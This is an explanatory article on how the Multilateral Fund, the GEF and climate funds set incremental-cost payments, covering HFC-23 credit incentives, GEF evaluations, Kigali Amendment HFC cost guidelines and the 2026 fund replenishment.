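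China started with five producers, with a grant of $95 million, according to the World Bank's *China Announces Major Reduction in Ozone Depleting Gases on International Ozone Day* (2014). That was a large commitment for the fund. A task force had estimated in 2011 that the fund would probably need between $390 million and $477 million in total for 2012 to 2014, including both factory conversions and closures, UNEP reported. At two of the five producers, closure also ended the release of HFC-23, a waste gas, according to Down To Earth's *China announces major cuts in industrial production of ozone depleting substances*. For several years, other buyers had been paying far more for this gas than it cost to destroy.

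### Waste gas at a market price

A plant that makes HCFC-22 also produces HFC-23, typically a few percent of its output. HFC-23 doesn't harm the ozone layer, but it is an extremely powerful greenhouse gas. Burning it requires an incinerator and some fuel, which cost little compared with the plant's sales.

Under the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), a scheme of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change, projects in developing countries earned one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or its equivalent in other gases, that they kept out of the air. Developed countries and their companies bought the credits to meet their emission limits. The scheme counted one tonne of HFC-23 as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

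A hypothetical plant makes 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year, which it sells for €15 million, and produces 300 tonnes of HFC-23 as waste. Destroying the HFC-23 costs €700,000 a year and earns about 3.5 million credits. At €10 each, the credits bring in €35 million, more than twice the plant's HCFC-22 sales. Under the agreed incremental cost formula, the owner would have received €700,000 a year.

In *Is the Global Carbon Market Working?*, Wara (2007) estimated that buyers would pay about €4.7 billion for HFC-23 credits, while capturing and destroying the gas would cost less than €100 million. He argued that it would be much cheaper to pay producers directly to destroy the gas, as the Multilateral Fund paid for conversions.

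Whether the difference was waste depends on the buyer's alternatives. If a European power company would otherwise have spent €20 to avoid a tonne of carbon dioxide, a €10 credit saved it money, even though the Chinese producer spent only 20 cents. Recipients got most of the surplus, which is what critics of incremental cost payments wanted for developing countries. China's government took 65 percent of the revenue from these credits, so the factory owners didn't keep it all. But with a fixed amount of money to spend on the climate, paying fifty times the cost leaves much less for other projects.

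The high price also gave owners a reason to produce more of the waste. Engineers can change how much HFC-23 a plant makes by running it differently. They normally try to make less, because HFC-23 uses up raw material that could have become HCFC-22. If the invented plant could run with only 150 tonnes of waste a year, making 300 instead would bring in another €17.5 million a year.

The extra gas would do no direct harm if the plant burned it, but buyers of the credits could emit another 1.75 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in return for the destruction of gas that would not have existed without the scheme. Total emissions would rise even if every tonne of HFC-23 was burned and metered. Accurate verification of the destruction would not reveal the problem because the error is in the baseline.

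The CDM's rules guarded against some of this. They admitted only plants with at least three years of operation between 2000 and 2004. This worked like the Multilateral Fund's cut-off date and removed the incentive to build new plants to earn credits for their waste. The rules also limited the HCFC-22 output that counted to past levels, and capped the waste that counted at 3 percent of output, or at the plant's historical rate if that was lower.

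Operators of old plants still had an incentive to run them badly. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse Incentives under the CDM*, examined the projects' monitoring data and found that some plants generated less HFC-23 during periods when they could not earn credits for it. Production also appeared to follow the crediting limits. The data can't show what managers intended, and waste rates can change for technical reasons, but it is hard to explain by chance why the rates were higher when the waste could earn credits. The CDM's board lowered the cap from 3 to 1 percent later in 2011, and the European Union barred HFC-23 credits from its carbon market from 2013.

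Russia provided a clearer test because its projects came under a related scheme with weaker international oversight and dropped their limits on waste gas partway through. The same plants could therefore be compared with and without the limits. Schneider and Kollmuss (2015), in *Perverse Effects of Carbon Markets on HFC-23 and SF6 Abatement Projects in Russia*, found that every project destroying HFC-23 or SF6, another powerful greenhouse gas, increased its waste gas to unprecedented levels once it could earn credits for the extra gas.

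A lump sum for closure doesn't create this incentive. Once China had agreed on $150 million, it could not raise the payment by making more CFCs. A producer could exaggerate before the agreement, but audits and past sales figures gave some protection at that stage. A plant that sold credits, by contrast, could benefit from a higher baseline every year.

Payments for credits could also make it more expensive to close plants. An HCFC-22 plant that earned €35 million a year from credits would lose that income by closing, so its owner could include it in a claim for lost profit. A few such claims would have used up all the money in China's HCFC agreement. The fall in demand for the credits around 2012 therefore probably reduced the compensation needed to close plants.

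It also left plants with incinerators but no buyer for the credits. In its 2013 agreement, China promised only "best efforts" to manage by-products. EIA's *China Agrees to Massive Climate Mitigation* noted that this did not require all plants to destroy HFC-23, and called on China to make destruction compulsory. India did so in 2016, when it ordered its five producers to capture and burn the gas, according to domain-b's *India joins protocol to phase out 85% of hydrofluorocarbons by 2045*. The order would prevent emissions equivalent to about 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide over 15 years. At €10 a credit, the same reduction would have earned €1 billion. An order also changes the baseline, because once the law requires a plant to burn its waste, the owner can no longer claim that the plant would have released the gas without payment. A government that hopes to sell credits therefore has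 a reason to put off the law.

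## 2006 to 2026: from calculation to reasoning at the GEF and the climate funds

While the Multilateral Fund was agreeing lump sums with chemical producers, the GEF still expected applicants to calculate incremental costs under the 1996 policy. In June 2005 the GEF Council agreed to an evaluation of how well this worked, and its Evaluation Office presented the results in December 2006.

The evaluators checked the documents of 140 projects that the GEF had endorsed or approved in 2005. Specialists then graded a sample of 86 projects on 37 criteria. The office also ran an online survey, which 159 people began and 119 finished, and interviewed 55 people, some of them during visits to Kenya, Malaysia, Panama and Thailand. It heard from too few government officials, and the survey respondents were not a representative sample. The document review is stronger evidence. All the projects in it had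 passed the GEF's checks, so GEF reviewers had let through any faults that the evaluators found.

Each project was supposed to include an annex on incremental cost with the six elements that the 1996 policy required.

| Required element | Annexes that included it | Graded strong or adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Development goals and baseline | 75% | 63% |
| Global environmental objective | 36% | 80% |
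| Alternative | 78% | 48% |
| Scope of the analysis | 22% | 49% |
| Costs | 84% | 46% |
| Process of agreement | 0% | 17% |

Sixty-four percent of projects covered only half of the elements, namely the baseline, the alternative and the costs. The low figure for the environmental objective matters less than it seems to, because most projects explained the objective elsewhere in their documents. The GEF pays "agreed" incremental costs, so it is harder to excuse that no annex had a section on how anyone had agreed on them. About 90 percent of the agency staff interviewed didn't know that the policy required this section.

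The terms also confused many people. A quarter of survey respondents said they did not understand "incremental cost" very well, and over half did not understand "system boundary". The GEF had never translated its guidelines from English. Conservation staff in Nairobi avoided the word "incremental" and told people in Swahili that the GEF was coming to "make life a bit better and make you work a bit harder".

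The GEF had made the confusion worse in 1999, when it issued simpler procedures without withdrawing the 1996 policy. The new procedures distinguished "substitutional" activities, which replace something in the baseline (such as building a cleaner power plant), from "complementary" ones, which add to it (such as training park wardens). Only substitutional activities needed a fully costed baseline. The division was sensible because the formula works best for substitutions, but applicants now had two sets of rules and no statement of which took precedence.

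Despite all this, the evaluators concluded that the principle of incremental funding was "alive and well". Project teams asked early on what global benefit the GEF's money would add, and most projects had clear global objectives. But a clear objective doesn't show that a project needed the GEF's money, and by the evaluators' own count, more than half of the projects gave too little evidence that it was additional.

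### A price settled before the calculation

Under the 1996 policy, the calculation was supposed to help determine the grant. In practice, the GEF's secretariat and the agency running the project usually settled a range for the grant first, based on how much money the GEF had, which country was involved and how much others would contribute. Agency staff or foreign consultants wrote the annex at the end, often using an earlier successful application as a model. By then the country could negotiate little except which activities the GEF's share would pay for.

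If the secretariat and the agency have settled on a $5 million grant for a $15 million project, the annex must show a baseline of no more than $10 million, whatever the country would really have spent. One long-serving agency employee called such calculations "a bit of higgledy piggledy and jiggery pokery". Interviewees also spoke of "baseline fudging" to reach the ratio of outside money to GEF money they thought a project needed for approval.

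The late timing was partly to blame. The evaluators compared the GEF with the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which asks applicants to compare existing funding with the cost of meeting their goals before it decides what to pay. They thought doing the analysis first gave it more influence on the decision.

Even an early calculation didn't always influence the GEF. In 1996 World Bank staff studied the incremental costs of a project in Ghana that included forest conservation. They found that most of the cost would fall on local communities, who would lose access to the forest. The GEF's secretariat rejected the analysis as nonstandard and asked the bank to remove it. The replacement showed most of the costs falling on national institutions, and the project later missed many of its conservation goals.

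The evaluators thought that such narrow readings of the rule had weakened projects. This case shows that the fund might refuse to count what people lose by giving up an activity even when a team could estimate the loss, and even in the year the fund's own policy called for including opportunity costs. A single case can't show that paying the communities would have saved this project.

### Forty percent of the full cost

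The projects' incremental costs averaged $13.3 million. The GEF paid $5.2 million of this, just under 40 percent, and others paid $8.1 million. Others therefore contributed about $1.60 for each GEF dollar, whereas the GEF usually claimed about $4. The higher figure includes baseline spending, which by definition would have happened anyway.

Some of the other $8.1 million came from aid donors, which is consistent with the conventions' promise that developed countries will meet "full" incremental costs. But governments supplied 58 percent of the part whose source the evaluators could identify, and the evaluators counted aid donors separately. Recipient governments therefore seem to have paid at least 22 percent of the incremental costs, or about $2.9 million per project. Their share could be larger, because the evaluators could not identify who paid another 24 percent.

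A government might reasonably pay for the part of a project that benefits its own people. But if it was required to pay for that reason, co-financing restored much of the net-cost rule that the 1996 policy had rejected. The word "full" then described the cost the parties identified, not the amount developed countries paid.

The evaluators argued that the large contributions from others in themselves indicated that the GEF's money was additional. This doesn't follow, because others who were willing to pay $8.1 million might have paid for some of the rest too. Their contributions show that they valued the project, but not that it would have failed without the GEF.

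In its paper for the Council, the GEF Evaluation Office also said that the GEF might sometimes have to pay the whole cost of a project. Its examples were early work on shared waters and countries whose projects offered unique global benefits but seemed too risky to other funders. It wanted the GEF to restore the idea of "full cost" from the 1996 policy, which recognised that producing a global benefit could impose local costs. Later guidance had dropped the reference to "full" incremental cost.

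### One page in place of a table

The evaluators recommended abolishing the calculation and its annex. They thought the calculation had become partly redundant because the GEF was introducing a ceiling on each country's funding for biodiversity and climate projects. The ceiling would depend mainly on the country's potential for global benefits and the quality of its governance. The Council instead told the secretariat to reform the process.

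In 2007 the secretariat issued new guidelines based on "incremental reasoning", an argument in words about what the GEF's money would add. According to the GEF Independent Evaluation Office's *An Evaluative Approach to Assessing the GEF's Additionality* (2020), applicants had to follow five steps. They had to describe business as usual, identify the global benefits and explain the GEF's role, three steps that reappeared in the GEF's 2011 guidelines. They also had to set out the results the project should achieve and negotiate the role of co-financing.

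For final approval, the applicant wrote one page on the difference between the underlying project and the GEF's addition. For the cleaner power plant, the 1996 policy required a table showing that it cost $30 million more than coal. Under the new approach, the applicant could instead explain why the country would otherwise choose coal, set a target for avoided emissions and say who would pay. An inspector could later check the emissions, but might not be able to tell from the page whether the extra cost was $30 million or $20 million.

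In 2011 the GEF partly returned to calculation by asking for quantitative estimates of the baseline project. It also promised to separate the baseline more rigorously from the GEF's addition. It clarified that co-financing meant money for the baseline and any money from others for the increment, and it stopped counting money for activities that the GEF's objectives didn't depend on. This addressed a problem the evaluators had found in some large World Bank projects, where money for reforming an entire energy sector counted as co-financing for a small renewable energy site.

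This definition gives applicants the opposite incentive from the formula. An applicant wants a low baseline to claim a large incremental cost, but a high one to show plenty of co-financing. These opposing incentives don't necessarily produce an honest figure, because an applicant who has already secured a grant of a certain size can raise the baseline until the ratio looks good.

The 2011 paper's instruction to consider what other sources could pay also changed what "agreed incremental cost" meant in practice at the GEF. It became closer to the amount left after others had contributed, whereas at the Multilateral Fund it was the part of a firm's extra cost that was eligible under the rules. If two countries planned identical projects with an extra cost of $10 million, and another donor was willing to give one of them $6 million, the GEF might agree to $4 million for that country and $10 million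 for the other.

### Whether the reasoning was any better

The evaluation office returned to the subject in 2018, reviewing 127 projects, 97 from the funding period of 2006 to 2010 and 30 from the two periods after that. Only 54 percent adequately explained the GEF's role in the designated section, and another 18 percent referred readers to an explanation elsewhere. The project documents for 39 percent contained no quantitative environmental baseline.

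One example of this reasoning comes from a project to make Chinese air conditioners more efficient. According to the project documents, the machines would remain relatively inefficient without the GEF's support because of barriers to making and selling better ones. This is plausible and explains the project's purpose, but it doesn't show how much efficiency would have improved anyway, or what removing the barriers should cost.

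The office proposed to judge projects by their additionality, meaning what happened because of the GEF's involvement. The GEF Independent Evaluation Office's *An Evaluative Approach to Assessing GEF's Additionality* (2018), the version for the Council, correctly dates the earlier evaluation to 2006, while the foreword to the 2020 edition gives 2016. The framework has six categories:

- environmental gains
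- changes in laws and regulations
- stronger institutions
- more money from other sources
- better living standards
- faster adoption of new technology

These categories include benefits that a comparison of equipment costs would miss. A $1 million project that leads a government to pass an efficiency law might do more than a $10 million project that replaces machines. But it is hard to prove that the project led to the law.

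In the office's review, 77 percent of the older projects had achieved their planned environmental gains. This figure overstates how well older projects did overall, because the office had selected only those with outcome ratings of moderately satisfactory or better.

Additionality is also a different question from price. Suppose the GEF paid $60 million for the cleaner power plant, twice its extra cost. If the country would otherwise have burned coal, all the avoided emissions would still be additional. The framework can help show whether the GEF made a difference, but not whether the GEF paid too much or too little.

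The reform therefore addressed the complaint about pointless paperwork. The GEF lost less measurement than it might seem, because applicants had often made the old figures fit grants others had already chosen. But the GEF also stopped trying to make the calculation good enough to set a price, and many projects still lacked the environmental data needed to judge their results.

### Adaptation and the cost of a changed climate

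Under its usual test, the GEF pays for global benefits, such as those from cutting emissions. A higher sea wall benefits mainly the people behind it, so the test leaves little for the GEF to pay for. In 2001 governments created two funds under the climate convention that could support such projects, the Least Developed Countries Fund and the Special Climate Change Fund. The GEF manages both.

According to GEF seminar slides from 2011, these funds pay the full "additional cost", meaning the extra cost that climate change imposes on a country's development. Normal development money, such as government budgets, aid and loans, pays for the baseline, which is what the country would do if the climate were not changing.

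Suppose a country needs a bridge that would cost $4 million in a stable climate. Climate change makes floods worse, so the bridge has to be higher and costs $5 million. The additional cost is $1 million. If the government would have built the higher bridge with its own money, an ordinary GEF baseline would be $5 million and the incremental cost would be zero. But the adaptation baseline is still $4 million, because it measures what the bridge would cost without climate change rather than what the government would spend without a grant.

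This helps the fund because a government can't raise its claim by threatening to build a worse bridge. It also makes the payment more like compensation for harm, though without a finding of fault. But nobody can observe the world in the baseline. An engineer might design the cheaper bridge from old flood records, but it is much harder to say how a whole region would have farmed in a climate that no longer exists. The GEF also offered a sliding scale as a standard way to set the fund's contribution.

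### The Green Climate Fund's dispute

The Green Climate Fund's board considered a similar rule for all its adaptation projects. *The Green Climate Fund's Proposed Approach to Costs*, a critique by the World Resources Institute, describes how the rule would have worked. An applicant would estimate what a similar project would cost in a world without climate change and subtract that from the cost of the proposed project. If a scheme to raise farmers' incomes by $10 a month would cost $3 million in a stable climate and $5 million with protection against drought, the fund would pay the $2 million difference. If the project would be unnecessary without climate change, the baseline would be zero and the fund would pay the full cost.

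According to the institute, the reason for the proposal was that the fund's money is for climate action, so other funders should pay for ordinary development. There is a good case for this, because if a climate fund buys water pipes that an aid agency was about to buy, the agency can spend its money elsewhere and the country may be no better protected against drought.

The institute objected that the two purposes are often inseparable. It described a very poor community where women travel long distances to collect well water of unreliable quality. Climate change makes the water scarcer, and the community asks for a pipeline. Suppose the pipeline costs $2 million. The baseline could be $2 million and the grant zero, because the community would have needed the pipeline in a stable climate too. But the baseline could equally be zero and the grant $2 million, because nobody was going to build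 it.

How much the fund pays depends on whether the baseline includes what people needed or only what somebody would have paid for. A baseline of needs is hardest on the poorest communities, because they have the most unmet needs. A baseline of actual plans is better for them, but it also turns a climate fund into a general source of money for places that other funders have neglected. The fund can defend either baseline, but it can't choose between them by costing the pipeline more carefully.

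The World Resources Institute also doubted that many projects had a baseline of zero. People in the Caribbean already needed cyclone warnings before climate change made the storms worse. To separate this existing need from the need added by climate change, a country might have to estimate how much climate change had worsened a storm. Leading research institutes were still developing methods for that calculation.

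The proposal let the board pay more than the incremental cost but did not specify when. The institute expected that board members would therefore keep settling the amount at the last minute, as they often did already. The institute preferred to let the fund choose among total cost, incremental cost and "beyond incremental cost", with the last depending on factors such as a community's vulnerability and its access to other money. Those factors would help applicants predict the board's decision, but someone would still have to decide how much more to pay for a given degree of vulnerability.

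### The GEF's money to 2030

The GEF began a new four-year funding period in July 2026. allAfrica reported that governments had promised the GEF close to $4.4 billion by the time of a pledging session that October at the biodiversity convention's meeting in Yerevan. The total included £330 million from the United Kingdom, €50 million from Spain and $4.5 million from Uzbekistan, a first-time donor. In the previous period, the GEF approved $4.64 billion for 649 projects, an average of about $7 million each.

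The report on the pledges mentions no change to the incremental cost rule, so the GEF presumably still combines the Instrument's commitment to meet "agreed incremental costs" with the reasoning it adopted in 2007. About 70 percent of the new money will support the biodiversity convention's objectives. Conservation often requires people to give up the use of land or forest, but the GEF Evaluation Office found that 62 percent of biodiversity projects from 2005 had no analysis of how their plans would affect different groups of people.

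## 2016 to 2026: new cost rules for HFCs and a fund smaller than the estimated need

While the GEF was replacing calculations with written reasoning, the Multilateral Fund had to work out again what it would pay, this time for a new group of chemicals. Many factories in developing countries had replaced CFCs and HCFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), some with the fund's money. HFCs don't harm the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. In October 2016 the treaty's parties agreed in Kigali to phase them down. If every country complies, the Kigali Amendment could avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to allAfrica.

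### Why the amendment reopened the formula

A refrigerator manufacturer that had switched from CFCs to HFCs at the fund's expense now needed another production line. Donors could reasonably ask why they should pay to convert the same factory twice. The manufacturer could reply that it had only done what the fund had approved.

India objected that incremental cost is less than the full cost of the transition, because the fund covers higher running costs for only a limited period. Donors could answer that the treaty commits them to pay only the agreed part of the extra cost, and that new coolants may get cheaper as more factories use them.

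The amendment's limits also made it harder to decide what a country had to be paid for. Each country measures its cuts from a treaty baseline, which is a quantity of gas, unlike the baseline in the cost formula. For most Article 5 countries, it is their average HFC consumption in 2020 to 2022 plus 65 percent of their earlier baseline for HCFCs. If a country used an average of 100 units of HFCs in those years and its HCFC baseline was 40 units, its treaty baseline is 126 units. A 10 percent cut lowers the limit to about 113, so the country can comply while using more HFCs than before. Strictly, a cut that the treaty doesn't require has no incremental cost.

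Most Article 5 countries must reach that 10 percent cut by 2029 and a 30 percent cut by 2035. For ten others, including India, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, the baseline years are 2024 to 2026. They must freeze their HFC use by 2028 and cut it by 10 percent by 2032, according to the *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026) by the treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP).

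The parties asked the Executive Committee to write cost guidelines within two years of adopting the amendment. The committee began discussing them in 2017, settled the funding for repair and servicing in 2023, and agreed on most of the guidelines in December 2024, in decision 95/86. Until then, a factory owner who wanted to give up HFCs could not look up the most the fund would normally pay. In May 2025 the committee added decision 96/50 on the starting point, which is the total national quantity eligible for funding. UNEP published the combined rules that August.

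### Which factories and which tonnes count

The parties had set the cut-off dates for new capacity in 2016. The fund won't pay to convert capacity installed after 1 January 2020 in most Article 5 countries, or after 1 January 2024 in the ten countries with later baseline years. These dates gave firms more than three years' notice in the first group and more than seven in the second, whereas the committee's 1995 cut-off date had left them no time to react. A firm could therefore have bought HFC machines in 2019 knowing that the fund might later pay to replace them. But demand for cooling was growing, and an immediate cut-off would have left the countries building new factories to bear the whole cost of converting them.

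Recipients got most of what they needed on second conversions. A factory that had moved to HFCs while phasing out CFCs or HCFCs can claim on the same terms as one that has never received help. The same applies to a firm that switched from HCFCs to one of the more damaging HFCs after 2016 under a plan the committee had already approved, or before 2025 with its own money. A firm that took the fund's money to adopt a less damaging HFC because nothing better was available can claim again if its country needs the further cut to meet the final limit.

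The last rule is more cautious because it lets the fund pay for an intermediate step and then for the final one. A firm that might otherwise keep using the worst gas while waiting for a perfect substitute can switch sooner, but donors may pay for two conversions when a longer wait would have required only one.

The committee subtracts each reduction it pays for from the country's starting point, so that the fund doesn't pay for it twice. It chose to measure the starting point in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that weights each gas by its effect on the climate, but put off deciding the level until its last meeting of 2029. In the example above, 126 units would be eligible if the starting point equalled the treaty baseline, but only 100 if it equalled actual HFC use. Countries are therefore planning their first cuts without knowing the total they can eventually claim for.

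Countries with very hot climates can exempt certain equipment from the limits, and the committee won't fund reductions in the HFCs used in that equipment while the exemption lasts. This follows from the formula, because a country has no compliance costs for a gas it doesn't yet have to give up.

### The new ceilings

The guidelines set cost-effectiveness thresholds for five kinds of manufacturing and leave the others to be judged case by case. The first two columns of figures come from the guidelines, and the third is the difference between the first two.

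| Sector | Threshold per kg | Operating allowance per kg | Left for equipment and other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household refrigerators | $13.76 | $5.75 | $8.01 |
| Commercial refrigeration | $16.50 | $5.50 | $11.00 |
| Home air conditioners | $13.60 | $7.60 | $6.00 |
| Commercial air conditioners | $15.00 | $7.90 | $7.10 |
| Polyurethane foam | $9.00 | $5.20 | $3.80 |

These rates apply to firms that use more than 15 tonnes of HFCs a year in refrigeration and air conditioning, or more than 20 tonnes in foam. For smaller firms, the rates are 32 percent higher in refrigeration and air conditioning and 40 percent higher in foam.

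| | Home air-conditioner maker | Foam maker |
|---|---|---|
| HFCs used each year | 100 tonnes | 20 tonnes |
| Ordinary threshold | $13.60 per kg | $9.00 per kg |
| Addition for a small firm | None | 40 percent |
| Threshold that applies | $13.60 per kg | $12.60 per kg |
| Ceiling | $1.36 million | $252,000 |
| Operating allowance within it | $760,000 | $104,000 |
| Left for equipment and other costs | $600,000 | $148,000 |

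If the air-conditioner maker's extra costs come to $900,000, it can claim only that amount, even though the ceiling is higher. The fund also deducts any foreign owner's share. If foreigners own 15 percent of the factory, a claim of $1.36 million falls to $1.156 million. TEAP assumed 15 percent for manufacturing as a whole, but the deduction for a real factory depends on who owns it.

The ceiling covers operating costs as well as equipment. The guidelines state this most clearly for small firms. If a small firm can show that the ordinary operating allowance isn't enough for a climate-friendly substitute, the committee will consider paying more, but only "within the applicable cost-effectiveness threshold". If the foam maker needed $130,000 for operating costs, it would have $122,000 left for equipment. For larger factories, the same rule follows from how the fund calculates cost-effectiveness,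 since it combines capital and operating costs in one figure.

The operating allowance also gives a rough idea of the money at stake in India's complaint. Suppose the air-conditioner maker puts one kilogram of coolant into each of 100,000 machines a year, and the substitute adds $10 to the cost of each machine. The firm's costs rise by $1 million a year. The allowance of $760,000 covers about nine months of the increase, after which the firm or its customers pay.

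The new thresholds count plain kilograms, whereas the fund's cost-per-kilogram figures of the 1990s weighted each chemical by the damage it did to the ozone layer. Suppose one air-conditioner maker uses 100 tonnes of a gas that warms the climate 2,000 times as much as carbon dioxide, and a second uses 100 tonnes of a gas that warms it 700 times as much. Both have a funding ceiling of $1.36 million, which is $6.80 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent in a year's use at the first factory and about $19.40 at the second. Counting kilograms makes sense for estimating what a factory needs, because a new production line costs much the same whichever gas it replaces, but it is little help in deciding which factory a climate fund should convert first.

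### Small firms and small countries

The addition for small firms means that a slightly larger firm can have a lower funding ceiling. A foam maker that uses 20 tonnes a year has a ceiling of $252,000. One that uses 21 tonnes gets the ordinary $9 per kilogram, so its ceiling is $189,000, and it would have to use 28 tonnes to reach $252,000.

To stop larger companies from claiming the higher rate for small firms, the committee counts all the HFCs a firm uses, not just those on the production line it wants to convert. In refrigeration and air conditioning, a firm also loses the higher rate if it makes more than 40,000 units a year or if a multinational owns any part of it. A firm just above the HFC limit could still qualify by using slightly less before it applies.

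The smallest workshops, which use less than 1.5 tonnes, can join an umbrella project that covers all the remaining firms in their sector. Each can receive up to two and a half times the ordinary threshold, which for a foam workshop is $22.50 per kilogram, or $22,500 for one tonne. The project's average can't exceed one and a half times the threshold, or the small-firm rate if it includes only small firms. In return, the country promises not to ask for more money for that sector. This addresses the workshops' problem better than the 1995 thresholds did, because larger firms with lower costs can bring down the average and donors know the total they will pay.

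Many countries have no factories that use HFCs, only repair shops that refill old equipment. The fund abandoned the per-kilogram calculation for these countries. A country that uses up to 360 tonnes a year in servicing receives a fixed sum for meeting the first 10 percent cut.

| Average yearly HFC use in servicing | Funding |
|---|---|
| Under 15 tonnes | $135,000 |
| 15 to 40 tonnes | $145,000 |
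| 40 to 80 tonnes | $158,000 |
| 80 to 120 tonnes | $170,000 |
| 120 to 160 tonnes | $180,000 |
| 160 to 200 tonnes | $190,000 |
| 200 to 300 tonnes | $325,000 |
| 300 to 360 tonnes | $360,000 |

The sums rise much more slowly than the tonnage, presumably because every country has to write regulations, train technicians and teach customs officers to recognise illegal imports, however little gas it uses. A country still has to show that it needs the money to make the cut. It can get another 20 percent by committing to a reduction equal to 10 percent of its actual average HFC use. A country that used 100 tonnes would get $204,000 with the commitment and $170,000 without it. The bonus matters because a treaty baseline that includes HCFCs may not require any real reduction at first.

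Larger countries receive up to $5.10 per kilogram for servicing. If that rate would give them less than the top group of small countries, the committee lets them claim at least as much as that group. This safeguard makes sense only if the rate applies to the kilograms a country cuts, not to everything it uses. A country that uses 500 tonnes and cuts 50 would get $255,000 at that rate, so it can claim up to $360,000 instead.

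### Lost profits, by name

The original Indicative List didn't explain how to value a closed chemical plant, and the committee had negotiated lump sums with China and India. The HFC guidelines are more explicit and let producers claim lost profit from closing plants or cutting production, compensation for displaced workers, and dismantling costs. Producers can also claim for converting plants to make substitutes where this is technically feasible and cost-effective.

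The formula for HFCs therefore explicitly includes payment for giving up a business. But the committee set no threshold or allowance for such payments and will consider them case by case, after countries have officially reported how much they produce.

Lost profit is harder to measure when a producer cuts production than when it closes. Suppose a producer sells 10,000 tonnes a year at a profit of $500 a tonne, and a government limit forces it down to 9,000 tonnes. The lost sales alone would reduce its annual profit by $500,000. But if the shortage raises the price by $60 a tonne, its profit rises from $5 million to $5.04 million. The fund would need to know how much of the price rise the limit caused, which an audit of the factory alone can't show.

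The committee hasn't had to pay for any such reduction by China or India yet. TEAP found that both countries were already producing far less HFC than their coming limits allow, so it expected them to need money in 2027 to 2029 only for preparing plans, not for investment. Under the formula, a limit that requires no change should lead to no investment funding, so a producer can't claim for customers it loses for other reasons, such as foreign buyers who stop using HFCs.

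The guidelines also cover the cost of reducing HFC-23, the waste gas that earned factory owners so much under the Clean Development Mechanism. The fund pays for measures such as destroying the gas or improving the process, not a market price for each tonne avoided. TEAP estimated that HFC-23 work and planning for HFC producers would together cost less than $12 million over the three years.

### How TEAP estimated the need

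In November 2025 the parties asked TEAP to estimate what the fund would need for 2027 to 2029. They told it to start from what countries had to do to comply and to stay independent of the fund's business plan. They also asked for a range of costs per kilogram based on past experience, not just on the committee's thresholds. This was sensible because many projects cost less than the threshold.

Developing countries must almost completely give up HCFCs by 2030. TEAP estimated that ending consumption would require $428 million in the three years based on the average costs of past projects, or $549 million based on the thresholds. Too few HFC projects had been completed for TEAP to use their costs, so it had to rely on the thresholds, and on its experts' advice for sectors without thresholds. If HFC conversions also turn out to cost less than the thresholds, the HFC estimate is too high.

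TEAP's HFC model calculated each country's required reductions and multiplied them by the cost per kilogram in each sector. It deducted 15 percent from manufacturing costs to account for foreign ownership, then spread the total over the nine years to 2035. It also added the cost of existing commitments, preparing projects, checking results and making equipment more energy-efficient.

| 2027 to 2029 | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
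|---|---|---|
| HCFCs | $451 million | $573 million |
| HFCs | $702 million | $1,053 million |
| National ozone offices, agencies and other standing costs | $129 million | $129 million |
| Total | $1,282 million | $1,755 million |

Most of the difference in the HFC figures comes from timing. TEAP offered two schedules, which both total about $2.3 billion by 2035 using its lower figures. The first puts $970 million in 2027 to 2029, while the second puts $702 million there and more in the next three years. Including the higher rates for small firms adds only about $80 million in 2027 to 2029. A donor who preferred the lowest estimate could therefore accept nearly all of TEAP's costs and pay later.

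A more serious objection is that TEAP measured reductions from the treaty baseline and treated the part of it that came from HCFCs as HFC use in servicing. In the earlier example, this would mean pricing reductions from 126 units, although the country used only 100. TEAP had reason to do this, since the treaty measures compliance from the same baseline and the committee hasn't yet decided on a starting point. But a payer who measured the cost from actual use could get a lower figure, particularly for the early cuts.

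Other choices lowered the estimate. TEAP left out the cost of the national units that manage projects, and it warned that including them and dropping the foreign-ownership deduction could raise the total by around 15 percent. But it also assumed that the 19 Article 5 countries that had not ratified the amendment by April 2026 would do so by 2029. If some don't, the fund will need less.

Governments discussed the estimate in July 2026 and agreed on guidance for a supplementary report, according to IISD, which publishes the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. The Bulletin reported that one proposal would have brought the needs of small countries into the cost-guideline review planned for 2028, and that delegates worked the proposal's ideas into the guidance. By the November meeting in Kigali, TEAP's range had fallen slightly, to between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion, according to allAfrica. KT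 Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) attributes the same range to the Environmental Investigation Agency, but the range is more likely TEAP's, because TEAP had to revise its estimate for the meeting.

### The $695 million

The Ozone Secretariat reported that the parties negotiated into the early hours of Saturday, 7 November, before agreeing on $695 million. That amount is 57 percent of TEAP's lowest revised estimate and 41 percent of its highest. Only $360 million of it is new money.

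The $695 million budget is larger than every earlier budget on TEAP's list except the $965 million for 2024 to 2026. But donors have promised the least new money since the fund's first three years, when the budget was $240 million. For 2024 to 2026, they promised $526 million. Adjusting these figures for inflation would make the new contributions look even smaller.

A year earlier, in the 2025 talks on TEAP's instructions, the United States had repeatedly argued that the last budget was too high and that the committee was unlikely to approve much more than half of it, according to EIA. The $335 million carried over is about 35 percent of that budget, so the forecast was only somewhat too low. Before the decision, allAfrica also reported concerns that financial pressures on governments and international bodies would make a large package difficult. The Ozone Secretariat described the outcome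 as "continued and adequate support" that also dealt with the efficient use of unspent money.

Many delegates complained that the $695 million replenishment did not reflect the real and growing needs of the next three years, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). Rwanda's environment minister had asked for an "adequate and predictable" budget because everything else depended on it. KBC's *Civil society calls for increased funding to implement Kigali Amendment* reported that a group of civil society organisations wanted financing to match Africa's ambition. Even EIA, a campaign group that wanted faster cuts, had recommended only a sum close to the previous $965 million, according to KT Press. That was well below TEAP's lowest estimate.

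The unspent money is weaker evidence of low need than it seems, because late rules and slow project preparation would have left money unspent even if every factory had needed it. The committee agreed on the main HFC cost rules in December 2024, at the end of the first year of the three-year budget. Countries and agencies then had to prepare projects, and the committee had to review them. By October 2026 it had approved first-stage HFC plans for 91 countries at a total of $174.5 million, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), or about $1.9 million each.

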